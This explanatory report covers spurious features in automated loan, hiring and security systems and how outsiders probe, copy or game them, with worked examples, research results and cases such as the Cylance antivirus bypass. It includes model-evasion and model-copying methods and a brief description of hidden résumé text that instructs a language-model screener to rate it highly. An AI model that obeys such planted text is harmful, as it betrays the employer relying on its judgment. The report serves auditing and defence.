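# How outsiders exploit irrelevant features in automated decision systems, and how explanations help find them

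## How a learned decision system comes to rely on irrelevant details

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use software to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, an interview or a closer medical look. In much of this software, a training program derived the decision rule from past cases with known results, rather than a programmer writing it. Such software is a *learned decision system*, and the derived rule is its *model*. The *owner* is the organisation that deploys the system and is responsible for its decisions. An *affected person* is someone the system makes a decision about, or someone who is harmed by a wrong decision.

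A *feature* is any property of the input that the model can use, such as income, a word or a file format. Some features that predicted the result in past cases have nothing to do with the question, and a model that relies on them will make mistakes. An *outsider* can also exploit these features to get the decision they want. An outsider is someone who can submit inputs and see some output but cannot see or change the model or its training data. Outsiders find such features by *probing*, which means submitting chosen inputs to learn how the decision depends on them. Owners and affected people often notice nothing because of *opacity*, which means that people cannot tell which features produced a decision. An *explanation* is a human-readable account of which features influenced a decision and how.

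### Fitting a rule to past cases

Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* describes how developers usually build a model to screen résumés. A developer gathers current employees' résumés and a measure of each employee's job performance, such as sales figures. The training program finds the keywords that successful employees tended to use, and the resulting model scores new applicants by those keywords.

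Loans work the same way, and an invented lender makes the arithmetic easy to follow. For each past loan the lender has the borrower's income and debt, the date on the application form, and whether the borrower repaid. Income and debt are in standard deviations from the mean, so 0 is average, and the two are independent of each other. Date is 1 if the form carries one of the last two days of a month, and 0 otherwise. Training produces this model:

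log-odds of repayment = −1.0 + 0.8 × income − 1.2 × debt + 2.0 × date

The odds are the chance of repaying divided by the chance of not repaying, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. To turn log-odds *z* back into a probability, compute 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Log-odds of zero correspond to 50%, and the lender approves anyone at 50% or more. (The weights are chosen for convenience. A real lender would hope for better borrowers.)

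An applicant with average income and debt of 0.3 has log-odds of −1.0 − 0.36 = −1.36, a predicted 20% chance of repayment, so the lender refuses. With a month-end date on the same form, the log-odds rise to 0.64, a predicted 65% chance, and the lender approves. Income would have to be 2.5 standard deviations higher to have the same effect. If income and debt follow a bell curve, the lender approves about 24% of people who apply on ordinary dates and about 76% of those who apply at the end of a month.

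### Why training rewards the date

Only 4% of the past forms had a month-end date. They came from one employer, whose staff had all passed vetting beforehand, and these borrowers repaid more often than other people with the same income and debt. The lender's file has a column for the date but none for vetting.

The training program starts with provisional weights, often all zero, and uses them to predict the chance of repayment for every past loan. It compares each prediction with the result, counting 1 for a loan repaid and 0 for a default. Then it adjusts the weights to make the recorded results more probable, and repeats the process until no adjustment helps. To decide which way to move the date weight, it subtracts the predicted probability from the result for each month-end form and adds up the differences. As long as the vetted borrowers repay more often than predicted, the sum is positive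 and the weight goes up. The weight stops changing when the predicted number of repayments among month-end forms equals the actual number. In this file that happens at 2.0, so the odds of repayment on a month-end form were e², or about 7.4, times the odds on a form from another date with the same income and debt.

The calculation doesn't include the reason for the difference. A feature that causes repayment and one that merely accompanies it contribute to the fit in the same way, and the program keeps whatever improves the predictions. Data on ten times as many loans wouldn't help if the lender collected it in the same way, because it would only make the estimate of 2.0 more precise.

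### What makes a feature spurious

A *spurious feature* is one that was correlated with the outcome in the training data but does not cause it, so changing the feature while holding the rest of the case fixed would not change the true outcome. For example, the date a loan applicant signs the form is spurious if it was correlated with repayment in the training data, because signing on the 30th instead of the 12th would change neither the applicant's bank balance nor the chance of repayment. Income is not spurious, because earning more would make repayment more likely.

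Statisticians who study causes use different notation for observing a feature and setting it. P(repay | date = 1) is the repayment rate among people whose forms happened to have a month-end date. P(repay | do(date = 1)) is the rate that would result if somebody set every form to a month-end date. Training estimates the first rate, which is high in the lender's file because it describes vetted staff. Once applicants choose their dates on purpose, the lender needs the second rate. If the model's 20% estimate was right for an ordinary date, the applicant in the example still has a 20% chance of repaying after switching to a month-end date, even though the model now shows 65%.

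The intervention has to change the fact itself, not just what the form says. Writing a false income on the form doesn't affect repayment, but income is not a spurious feature, because actually earning more would help the applicant repay. The distinction matters for exploitation because a lender can catch a false income by asking for payslips, while an applicant who waits until the 30th hasn't lied.

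The same loan can illustrate several other terms. A *paired test* runs the same case twice with one feature changed and compares the decisions, as above with the date. A *counterfactual explanation* names a change to the input that would have changed the decision, such as "With a month-end date, the lender would have approved you." An *attribution* gives each feature a number for its share in the model's output. Here the numbers come straight from the equation (−0.36 for debt, +2.0 for the date), but complex models need special methods. A *surrogate model* is a copy built from the original's observed outputs. An outsider could build one by sending in many forms, recording the answers and fitting a new model to them. A *held-out test* measures accuracy on past cases kept back from training. A model that relies on the date would pass it easily, because those cases also include vetted staff.

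### Shortcut learning

Machine-learning researchers encountered many forms of this problem before they had a common name for it. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped the cases under the name *shortcut learning*. The paper is about neural networks, which are models with many layers of simple arithmetic units. Nobody picks the features for such a network by hand, so it can use features that nobody thought of.

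In one small experiment, researchers trained a three-layer network on pictures of stars and moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network sorted new pictures with the same layout very well, but when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, it did no better than guessing. At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A person would go by shape, but nothing in the training pictures favors that rule over the others.

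The same thing happens with photographs. Networks that recognised cows on grass failed to recognise them at the beach, and one network labelled a green hillside with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep. Given a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, standard networks classified it as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues trace these errors to the type of training, which selects any feature that reliably separates the categories in the training data. They also found that larger datasets offer little protection, because large real-world datasets usually contain many shortcuts too. The networks they discuss date from 2020 or earlier and are now outdated, but the argument doesn't depend on the type of model and also applies to the lender's four-term equation.

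Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on data like the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from it. Unlike the definition above, this one can miss features that outsiders could exploit. For example, a model that predicts lung cancer from yellow-stained fingers may work in many new hospitals, since smokers everywhere stain their fingers, and so may never fail the kind of test they have in mind. But the stain is still a spurious feature, because scrubbing it off doesn't prevent cancer, and someone could lower their risk score by doing so. The definition by intervention is therefore safer when the concern is outsiders, since they intervene on features.

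### Where spurious features come from

The lender's model came to rely on the date because one batch of cases reached the file by a different route from the rest. Geirhos and colleagues describe a real example in which a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The model could identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token that staff at one hospital placed in the picture. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the model could predict it reasonably well from the hospital, with little information about the lungs.

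A model can also learn to rely on record-keeping details that reveal the outcome. Suppose a lender's collections department gives every loan that goes bad a new reference number from its own series, and the whole archive is later used for training. The reference number predicts default nearly perfectly in the training data, because staff assigned it after the default. File names, scan times and row order can reveal the outcome in the same way. Sometimes the only harm is that the model performs badly in use, since new applications have no such numbers yet. Applicants can exploit the leak when they control the detail, such as a file name.

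The habits of past decision-makers are harder to remove, because they affect the outcomes recorded in the training data. Amazon began building a résumé-screening tool in 2014. According to Hinkle (2019), in *Employment Discrimination in the Digital Age*, the company trained it on the résumés of people it had hired over ten years, most of them men. Hilligoss, on the labour-law blog OnLabor, says the résumés came from applicants. The tool marked down graduates of all-women colleges, and Amazon shelved it when the company could not be sure the tool would not find other discriminatory ways of sorting people.

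The word "true" matters in the definition of a spurious feature because the recorded result can differ from the true one. If past managers favoured men, changing the name on a résumé would have changed the recorded result, which was the managers' decision, but not how well the person did the job. Measuring performance instead of hiring only partly solves this. Brookings points out that performance reviews are subjective, and that a model can appear valid because it accurately predicts biased reviews.

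### Jared and lacrosse

The most quoted example in hiring has little evidence behind it. Dave Gershgorn reported it for the news site Quartz in October 2018, based on an account from Mark Girouard, an employment lawyer. One of Girouard's clients was considering a résumé-screening tool and wanted to know what it selected for. An audit of the tool found that the two facts most indicative of job performance were being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school, and the client did not use the tool.

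Upturn (2018), a US research and advocacy group, repeated the story that December in *Help Wanted*, its report on hiring algorithms. *High Tech Hiring*, an article on a University of North Carolina law site, cites Upturn for it. The details changed as the story spread from there. Hinkle says the vendor itself revealed the finding. Tilleke & Gibbins' *The Dangers of Employee Recruitment on Autopilot* (2023) adds, without giving a source, that many high-performing employees were named Jared. Brookings attributes the preference for lacrosse to the tool that Amazon "supposedly" built, which is a different story.

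The only source for this is one lawyer's account of an unnamed vendor's tool. Nobody has published the data, the model or the size of the two effects, and the retellings add no evidence. The account is believable because ordinary training could easily produce such a result, but one case doesn't show how often this happens.

It is unclear why the two features, being named Jared and having played lacrosse, scored so well. Hilligoss takes them as signs of affluent white men, who dominated the pool of past employees. Chance could also have played a part. If a developer tests 5,000 irrelevant words on a small staff, and each has a 1% chance of looking strongly predictive by luck, about 50 of them will. Testing on held-out data tends to expose these lucky words, but words that reflect a real skew in the workforce would pass. Unlike the name Jared, having played lacrosse might also be a weak cause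 of performance, since Brookings notes that people with experience of team sports might do better in teams.

The journalist Hilke Schellmann provides better support for the general pattern. She interviewed lawyers and psychologists whom companies had brought in to vet such tools before buying them. In *AI in the Job Market*, a 2025 WNYC radio interview, she said that one tool added points for the word "baseball" and subtracted them for "softball", though the opening was for a generic desk job. In another case, the word "Thomas" predicted success. One lawyer had found a deficiency in every tool examined, and another in one out of four. These tools and employers are also unnamed, so outsiders cannot check the findings, but they come from more than one reviewer and product.

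### Screeners built on language models

Many newer screeners use a general language model, which is trained on huge amounts of text and may never have processed data on the employer's past hires. In that case, cleaning up the employer's records doesn't help, because any spurious features come from the general text or from the developer's later training. An applicant's name can still affect the result. In a 2024 University of Washington study, summarised by the law firm Fisher Phillips, AI screeners preferred résumés with White-associated names 85% of the time, though the models tested are now old.

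*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) had language models write the summary at the top of a résumé, in 30 to 80 words, then asked a model acting as résumé screener which of two résumés was stronger. The models tended to favour summaries they had written themselves. Which model wrote the summary is a feature that hardly existed when Upturn wrote. It has no effect on how well the applicant would do the job, and any applicant with access to the screener's model can use it to rewrite the summary in a minute.

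## Who might probe the system, and how they find inputs that change its decision

Outsiders' chances of finding an easy change that works, such as the rewritten résumé summary, depend on their position. An owner can describe that position before running any tests by listing who gains from a different decision, what they see, how many tries they get, and how hard each feature is for them to change. Security engineers call this description a *threat model*.

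### Writing down the threat

Applicants whom the invented lender refuses have an interest in changing its decision. A broker who advises hundreds of them has a larger interest, because one discovery can help every client. Getting the loan may also harm some applicants. Someone with a 20% chance of repaying who is approved because of a month-end date will probably default.

An outsider who sees only the decision learns little, because most changes to the input don't alter it. A score is more informative because it can show progress before the decision changes. If the predicted chance of repayment rises from 20% to 35%, the outsider knows that the change helped, even though the lender still refuses the loan. An explanation can directly identify the feature that affected the decision, and this helps attackers as well as honest applicants.

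The number of attempts an outsider gets varies widely and depends on the application, not the model. A home buyer gets few attempts at a mortgage, while a spammer can send thousands of messages to a test account. Huang, Joseph and colleagues discuss such limits alongside their classification of attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Liu, Du and colleagues separate one-shot attacks, which allow a single attempt, from iterative attacks, which find better changes but need more submissions.

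*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) presents a method for loan forms, card payments and other data laid out in fields. It assigns a monetary cost to each change and a gain to each successful attack, and assumes the attacker goes ahead only if the gain exceeds the cost by some margin. If detection would bring a penalty, the expected penalty is subtracted from the gain. System owners rarely know exactly what a change costs other people, but a lower bound is enough, because a system that withstands attackers when a change costs them $20 also withstands them when it costs $50.

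One of their three datasets covers about 300,000 applicants for home loans. The researchers assumed that an applicant could change 28 of the 33 fields they used, including the time of the loan appointment. Some of those fields may be harder to change than they assumed, but an appointment time is easy to choose.

For the invented lender, a written description of the threat might look like this. Approval is worth $2,000 to an applicant. Applicants see only the decision and can apply twice a year, while a broker sees the decisions on 300 clients a year. Waiting for a month-end date costs about $20 in inconvenience. Lowering debt by one standard deviation costs $6,000, and raising income by one standard deviation costs $10,000 in training and lost time.

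### Threats that need other defences

Much research on attacks concerns *imperceptible perturbations*, which are changes to an image or a text that people don't notice but that completely change the model's output. The usual approach, as Liu and colleagues describe it, keeps the distance between the original and the altered input small. Kireev and colleagues argue that this approach doesn't suit forms. Nobody can say whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is perceptible, and a fraudster who gets a $2,000 payment past a detector instead of a $200 one has made a very visible change and a larger profit. A month-end date is visible too, but the lender's staff have no reason to object to it.

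*Poisoning* means tampering with the training data so that training produces a faulty rule. An outsider by definition can't do this, and the lender's model learned to give weight to the date without anyone's interference. Over time, though, outsiders can influence the training data indirectly, because the loans that applicants obtain with a chosen date end up in the training file for the next model.

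An applicant can also hide instructions in a document, such as white text telling a language model to rate the résumé highly. This works because language models tend to follow instructions wherever they occur in the input. It doesn't depend on any correlation in past cases, so removing hidden text doesn't stop a name or a date from affecting the decision.

### What an applicant will pay for

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes the applicant's choice as a game. Its opening example is the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school used the number of books to select pupils, parents could fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

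In the game, the owner publishes a decision rule f, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for refusal. A person with features x then picks the features x′ that maximise

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where c(x, x′) is the cost of getting from x to x′. Moving from refusal to acceptance is worth 2, so people facing refusal make a change only if the cheapest one that works costs less than 2. People whom the rule already accepts stay as they are.

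For the lender's applicants, 2 units correspond to $2,000. The applicant with average income and debt of 0.3 had log-odds of −1.36 on an ordinary date, so they need another 1.36 to be approved.

| Change | Size needed | Cost | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay off debt | 1.13 standard deviations | $6,800 | 6.8 |
| Earn more | 1.7 standard deviations | $17,000 | 17 |
| Wait for a month-end date | none beyond the date itself | $20 | 0.02 |

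Only the date is worth paying to change. Spurious features are often the easiest to change, because many of them record how or when a case arrived, or how somebody worded it. To change a cause of repayment, the applicant has to change their finances. There are exceptions, such as education, since a degree is expensive. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) gives education as a feature that might predict repayment only because both depend on social background. An owner should therefore consider both a feature's weight in the model and how hard it is for the applicant to change.

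An owner who expects gaming can set a stricter threshold for acceptance. Hardt and colleagues showed how to compute a nearly optimal rule of this type when costs are *separable*. In the simplest case, each state has a value, and a move costs the difference between the two values, or nothing if the new state's value is lower. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that moving between any two states then costs nothing in at least one direction. For example, if going from renting to owning a home costs something, going back must cost nothing.

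Raising the approval threshold also hurts people who don't game the system. Suppose the lender keeps its model but requires log-odds of 2.0 instead of 0. Applicants with month-end dates then face the standard that used to apply to everyone else, and the lender approves about 24% of them. On ordinary dates, approvals fall from 24% to about 2%. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) argues more generally that the best rule for the owner places a high burden on the people it judges, and that some groups can game more easily than others. Gaming can still harm the owner too. According to the summary in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), Hardt and colleagues' rule did better than a standard one under gaming, but accuracy still fell as gaming increased.

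### Telling gaming from improvement

Hardt and colleagues judge every decision against the person's original features, which assumes that changing those features cannot affect the true outcome. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) drops that assumption because some changes, such as paying off debt to satisfy a lender, do make an applicant more likely to repay.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, say a rule encourages improvement if the average true outcome is higher after people respond to it than before. Otherwise, it encourages gaming. Their example is a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, the rule raises skill. But if skilled engineers just tend to contribute more, extra contributions raise applicants' scores without raising their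 skill. The company's past data may look the same in both cases.

Miller and colleagues then proved that designing rules for improvement requires causal knowledge. Suppose someone had a procedure that always either produced a rule that encourages improvement or correctly reported that none exists. Take two linked variables, A and B, where it is unclear which causes the other. Ask the procedure for a rule that gets people to raise B, and set the costs so that they can change A for free but can't afford to change anything else. If A causes B, a suitable rule exists. If B causes A, changing A does nothing for B, and the procedure has to report failure. Its answer reveals the direction of the link, and one request for each link settles all of them. Past data alone generally can't do that, so the procedure must be using causal knowledge, whether or not its designers call it that. (The proof assumes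 that for every causal link there is some change to the cause that raises the effect on average.)

So the lender can't learn from its loan file whether the date is spurious, however well the model fits. To tell, somebody has to find out why one employer's staff applied at the end of the month, or the lender has to assign dates at random and compare repayment. Miller and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't rule out getting such knowledge.

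They also show that a rule can encourage improvement while using only a non-causal feature. A higher coding-test score doesn't make anyone a better engineer, but people will study if that is the easiest way to raise their score. If buying leaked answers is easier, they will do that instead.

Góis and colleagues prove that a rule based only on causal features can reach zero error once people have adapted to it, and that the error stays at zero however much more effort people are willing to make. The rule sets a high standard, and people meet it by actually improving. If a rule also uses spurious features, people can put the same effort into changes that only produce false approvals. The guarantee needs strong assumptions, above all that everyone can improve enough to make their outcome certain, which few lenders could count on. The experiments also use synthetic data. Still, the result gives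 system owners a reason to care about which features applicants put their effort into changing.

### Changing one field at a time

Owners can run the same searches as outsiders on their own systems, without the outsiders' limit on tries. In the simplest search, a series of paired tests, the owner changes one field in a refused file, resubmits it, and restores the field before moving on to the next. With 20 fields and five alternative values for each, testing one file takes at most 100 submissions.

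Testing one refused file may not be enough to find the effect of the month-end date. The date adds 2.0 to the log-odds, so it reverses a refusal only when the applicant's log-odds lie between −2.0 and 0. About 51% of all applicants fall in that range, and the lender refuses about 76% of applicants on ordinary dates, so the date turns about 68% of refusals into approvals. A test on one randomly chosen refused file therefore has a 32% chance of missing the effect. Testing three files reduces that chance to about 3% (0.32 × 0.32 × 0.32) but takes up to 300 submissions.

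An owner who can read the score needs only one file to see the date's effect in this model, because the log-odds rise by 2.0 on every form. In more complex models, a feature's effect can depend on the other features, so trying several files still makes sense.

Changing one field at a time misses changes that work only in combination. Twenty fields make 190 pairs, and if each field has five values, testing every combination of values for every pair takes 4,750 submissions per file. Kireev and colleagues use a *greedy search* instead, which at each step makes the single change that raises the score most per dollar, then continues from the altered file. In their tests, keeping 10 or 100 candidates at each step instead of one did not noticeably raise the success rate. One attack can take thousands of runs of the model. A computer can finish these in seconds, but nobody could do the same by sending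 in loan applications. The method can still miss a pair of changes if neither helps on its own.

A larger gap in either search is that it covers only the fields and values the tester thinks of. The model may also use the uploaded file's name or the hour it arrived, neither of which appears on the form.

### Searching from decisions alone

Earlier theoretical work had assumed that attackers know the model perfectly. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked what attackers can do if they see only decisions. Their attacker starts with one case that the system blocks and one that it lets through, can submit any other case, and knows what each change costs. The cost of a case x is

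a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

where xᵃ is the case the attacker would ideally submit and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. For a spammer, xᵃ is the message that sells best. The task is to find the cheapest case that gets through, or one that costs at most k times as much. Lowd and Meek count the task as feasible if the number of submissions grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of features and the length of the descriptions of the model and the two starting cases. The attacker doesn't have to reconstruct the whole model.

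The search begins by changing the blocked case into the accepted one, one feature at a time. Suppose the lender refused an applicant with average income, debt of 0.3 and an ordinary date, and approved someone with income of 0.5, debt of 0.1 and a month-end date. Raising the income on the first form to 0.5 gives log-odds of −0.96, and then lowering the debt to 0.1 gives −0.72, so the lender still refuses both times. Changing the date to month-end raises the log-odds to 1.28 and the lender approves, so the date must matter. With n features this takes at most n submissions, or 20 for a 20-field form. This step finds only one influential feature. Income and debt also matter, but they differ too little between these two forms for either to flip the decision, whatever the order of the changes.

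An outsider can then measure how much a feature matters, again without seeing a score. At average income and an ordinary date, the lender's decision flips at a debt of −0.83. With a month-end date, it flips at +0.83. The month-end date therefore affects the decision as much as a change of 1.67 standard deviations in debt. The outsider can find each flip point by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. If the range starts as −4 to 4, ten submissions locate the point to within 0.01, so the comparison takes about 20. This gives only the ratio of the two weights, but the ratios are enough for an attacker, because multiplying every weight and the threshold by the same positive number leaves all decisions unchanged.

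Lowd and Meek proved two bounds for *linear classifiers*, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, as the lender's model does. If every feature can take any numerical value, an attacker can get as close as they like to the minimum cost with a polynomial number of submissions. The minimum-cost attack changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, because changing that feature moves the total furthest for a given cost.

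The problem is harder if every feature is a yes or a no. Even deciding whether a given feature can affect the decision is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows how to solve it quickly in general. But if an attacker considers all changes equally undesirable, they can still find an accepted case with at most twice the minimum number of differences from the ideal one. The method starts from a known accepted case and undoes its differences from the ideal one wherever the case stays accepted. It also tries to replace two differences with one, and stops when neither step works.

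The researchers tried the second method on two spam filters that they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the simulated attacker could only add or remove words that were on a list. In more than half of the successful runs, the attack changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed, and the worst attack changed 50% more. With a 23,000-word dictionary, the median attack took 261,000 submissions against one filter and 119,000 against the other. With the 1,000 most common words, it took 25,000 and 10,000. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the search failed at the start because no swap of words between the two messages changed the decision.

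The bounds are mathematical, so they still hold wherever their assumptions do, even though spam filters have changed a great deal since 2005. They assume a linear model that stays the same throughout the search and always gives the same answer to the same input. They also assume that the attacker knows the features and can submit any combination of them. Strictly speaking, neither bound covers the lender's form, because it mixes numbers with a yes-or-no date. Lowd and Meek left open what happens with noisy answers, frequent retraining, unknown features, or an attacker who can only watch. A screener built on a language model isn't linear and may give different answers to the same résumé. An owner can still swap one feature at a time on such a system, but has to repeat each submission to separate the effect of the change from the noise.

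### Copying the model

An outsider who can see scores may be able to copy the model. The lender's model has four unknown numbers: the constant and three weights. Suppose the lender's website shows the predicted chance of repayment as a whole percentage. An outsider submits a form with average income and debt and an ordinary date, and gets 27%. Raising only income by one standard deviation gives 45%, raising only debt by one standard deviation gives 10%, and changing only the date gives 73%. Converting the percentages to log-odds and subtracting the first result from each of the others gives weights of 0.79, −1.20 and 1.99. The true values are 0.8, −1.2 and 2.0, so four submissions were enough even though the percentages were rounded.

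*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) describes equation-solving attacks of this type and demonstrates model copying on two commercial services, BigML and Amazon. An outsider who sees only decisions can still fit a surrogate model to them, though less effectively. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports that some alternatives to equation-solving needed up to 100 times as many submissions. The BigML and Amazon services are now old, but researchers have also defeated security products in use, including ones from Proofpoint and Cylance.

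Once outsiders have a surrogate, they can privately test millions of changes on it and submit only the promising ones. Liu and colleagues note that inputs designed to fool a surrogate often fool the original too. Limiting the number of submissions therefore protects the owner less than it seems to, because outsiders need the original only to build the surrogate and check the final candidates.

Owners can use the same method in an audit. An employer often can't see inside a screening tool it buys, but it can fit a surrogate to the tool's past decisions to find suspicious features quickly. Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019), in *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, recommend checking how vulnerable systems are to copying. They also warn that surrogates are usually rough approximations. A feature may matter in the copy but not in the original, or the reverse,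 so the owner needs to confirm each suspicion with a paired test on the real system.

### Pooling results from many applicants

Applicants who can't experiment can still share information with each other. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions OpenSCHUFA, a project that collected data from volunteers to reconstruct the secret formula of the German credit bureau SCHUFA.

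The broker in the lender's threat model could find the month-end effect without submitting any extra applications. If month-end dates are as common among the 300 clients as in the lender's past file, 12 of their forms have one. The lender approves about 9 of those 12 and about 70 of the other 288. A broker who compares approval rates for every field will also find some gaps that are due to chance, but a significance test or a few applications deliberately dated at month-end would distinguish these from real effects.

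Ghalme and colleagues simulated pooling with 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. The simulated lender kept its rule secret. It had built the rule with Hardt and colleagues' method, which makes approval harder to get to allow for gaming. Each simulated applicant saw some other applicants' features and the lender's decisions on them, fitted a surrogate model to this data and changed their own features accordingly. They could change six features, including card use and the number of credit enquiries.

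With 128 cases to learn from, some applicants moved in the right direction and others moved almost at random. With 1,024 cases, most moved in the right direction, but many did not move far enough to be approved. When applicants had very few cases, roughly half of the creditworthy ones who would have succeeded under a public rule failed under the secret one. In one example, the lender would have approved a woman as she was, but it had refused all but one of the people she knew. She drew the wrong conclusion from their cases and changed her features, and the lender refused her.

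Secrecy also hurt the lender. Its error rate was about 9 percentage points higher than with a public rule when applicants had few cases to learn from, and still about 4 points higher when they had 4,096. Ghalme and colleagues call this difference the *price of opacity*. It can be large even when the surrogates are good, because people who change their features to pass a cutoff stop just beyond where they think it is. If the real cutoff is slightly further on, all of them fall short.

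This is a good argument for publishing a rule that already allows for gaming. It doesn't apply to the invented lender, whose rule doesn't allow for gaming and depends on applicants not knowing about the date. Applicants also can't fall slightly short of a month-end date, so even a crude surrogate would be enough to exploit the rule.

Hardt and colleagues had already warned that secrecy is a weak defence, since information leaks and outsiders can learn from decisions. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) studies partial disclosure, where people know a set of possible rules but not which one will apply. The right amount of ambiguity produced the best outcomes. Such ambiguity may discourage expensive changes, but it would do little to stop applicants from exploiting the date. Waiting for the end of the month costs $20 and approval is worth $2,000, so an applicant who compares these amounts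 will wait if there is more than a 1% chance that the date makes the difference.

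## What outsiders have found in systems in use

The lender and the broker are invented, but researchers and journalists have run similar searches on products that companies sell. Most of the replies came from the vendors that built the products rather than the owners that deployed them. The product tests date from 2019 to 2021 and describe the products as they were then. Since then, researchers have turned to language models that screen résumés, with several studies in 2026.

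### Cylance's antivirus

BlackBerry's subsidiary Cylance sold an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify program files as malicious or harmless. In July 2019 the Australian security firm Skylight announced a way to get known malware past it. Skylight's researchers had worked out which features the product extracted from a file, so they knew more than an outsider who sees only its decisions. They noticed that the product gave special treatment to files from a certain video game. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public notice from the CERT Coordination Center, which tracks software flaws, links this treatment to unusual design choices Cylance had made to let trusted programs through.

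The researchers added text from the game to malicious files. They did not have to rewrite the malware, which remained as dangerous as before.

Skylight reported that the trick worked on over 83% of 384 malicious files, according to SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*. CERT Coordination Center gives the researchers' figure as about 85% and Cylance's as 50%. The difference may come from the choice of files, but it matters little to an attacker. Even at 50%, someone with five malicious programs has a 97% chance of getting at least one through, if each program's success is independent of the others'.

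Skylight had withheld some details but gave Cylance no advance warning. Within three days, Cylance had a fix that added tampering checks to the software that extracts features, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The company denied that the bypass was universal, saying that the technique got past one of the product's components in certain circumstances.

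Cylance called the flaw "fully remediated". The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the game's text from working, but thought that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It inferred this from cases where researchers had fooled neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, rather than from a test of the repaired product. Neither CERT's notice nor SecurityWeek reports that any attacker used the trick.

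### Proofpoint's spam scores

In 2019, the spam engine in Proofpoint's email filtering software wrote numerical scores into each message's headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. Senders could sometimes read these scores by writing to a nonexistent address at a Proofpoint customer, whose mail server might return the message with the scores still attached.

MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, describes how an outsider could collect email scores, fit a surrogate model to them, and use it to write emails that scored better. The entry doesn't include how much better they would score or how many more would reach an inbox. It rates the flaw's severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10, and the difficulty of an attack as high.

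Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) did not dispute that outsiders could copy the score, but argued that the copy was of little use. The score was an intermediate result that did not directly block mail, and the engine handled only spam, not viruses. Proofpoint also changed its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers ran a second engine that adapted to each recipient in real time.

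Changing the rules often can make probing harder, but only if the new rules make what the outsider has learned out of date. Proofpoint published no test of this. Its practical advice to customers was more convincing. They could refuse mail to invalid addresses before it triggered a reply, or remove the scores from the headers, which Proofpoint said would not make the filter less effective.

The company's severity rating indicates that working attack code existed, and MITRE's entry links to the researchers' code. Neither document reports a spammer using it.

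### Two personality predictors

Humantic AI and Crystal sell software that predicts a job applicant's personality from a résumé or a LinkedIn profile. Employers can rank candidates by how well the predicted traits match an ideal. Applicants normally don't see their scores. To get access to them, Rhea, Markey and colleagues spent about $3,000 on memberships for their study, *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022). They collected material from 94 graduate students in New York and ran the tests between November 2020 and September 2021.

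They changed the file format, the source of the text, and whether the résumé contained a link to the applicant's LinkedIn profile. They measured the effect with rank correlation, which is 1 if two versions put the candidates in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. A standard textbook on psychological testing sets 0.90 as the minimum for decisions about individuals and recommends 0.95. Each range below runs from the least stable trait to the most stable.

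| Comparison | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| PDF and plain text | 0.82 to 0.92 | not reported |
| PDF and Word file | not reported | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Résumé and LinkedIn profile | 0.23 to 0.53 | −0.31 to 0.30 |
| Résumé with and without a LinkedIn link | not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |

File format is a spurious feature, since saving a résumé as a PDF doesn't change the applicant's personality. For two people, Crystal's score for "Steadiness" was about 30 with plain text and about 60 with a PDF. For two others, the PDF roughly halved the score. The researchers found no overall tendency for one format to score higher, so a general rule such as "always send a PDF" wouldn't help applicants. Someone with an account could still try both versions and send whichever scored better. Crystal had scored the PDFs four months before the plain text, so a change to the model may explain part of the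 difference, although identical résumés got identical scores a month apart.

Humantic AI did well on file format, but the test compared PDFs with Word files, so it doesn't show how the system would have handled plain text.

The low correlations between résumés and LinkedIn profiles are harder to interpret because the two documents contain different text, so this was not a paired test with only one feature changed. They do show that an employer shouldn't rank one applicant's résumé against another's profile, though both products allowed this. Humantic AI's range in the table comes from only the 27 people whose résumés didn't mention LinkedIn. When a résumé contained a LinkedIn link, the system apparently took information from the profile instead.

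Humantic AI also stored a lasting link between a LinkedIn profile and an email address that appeared with it in a document, even if the address belonged to someone else. The researchers could then change the profile's score by submitting a different résumé. They experimented only with their own accounts, but warned that an attacker could exploit the link. Such an attack might harm an applicant who had done nothing unusual.

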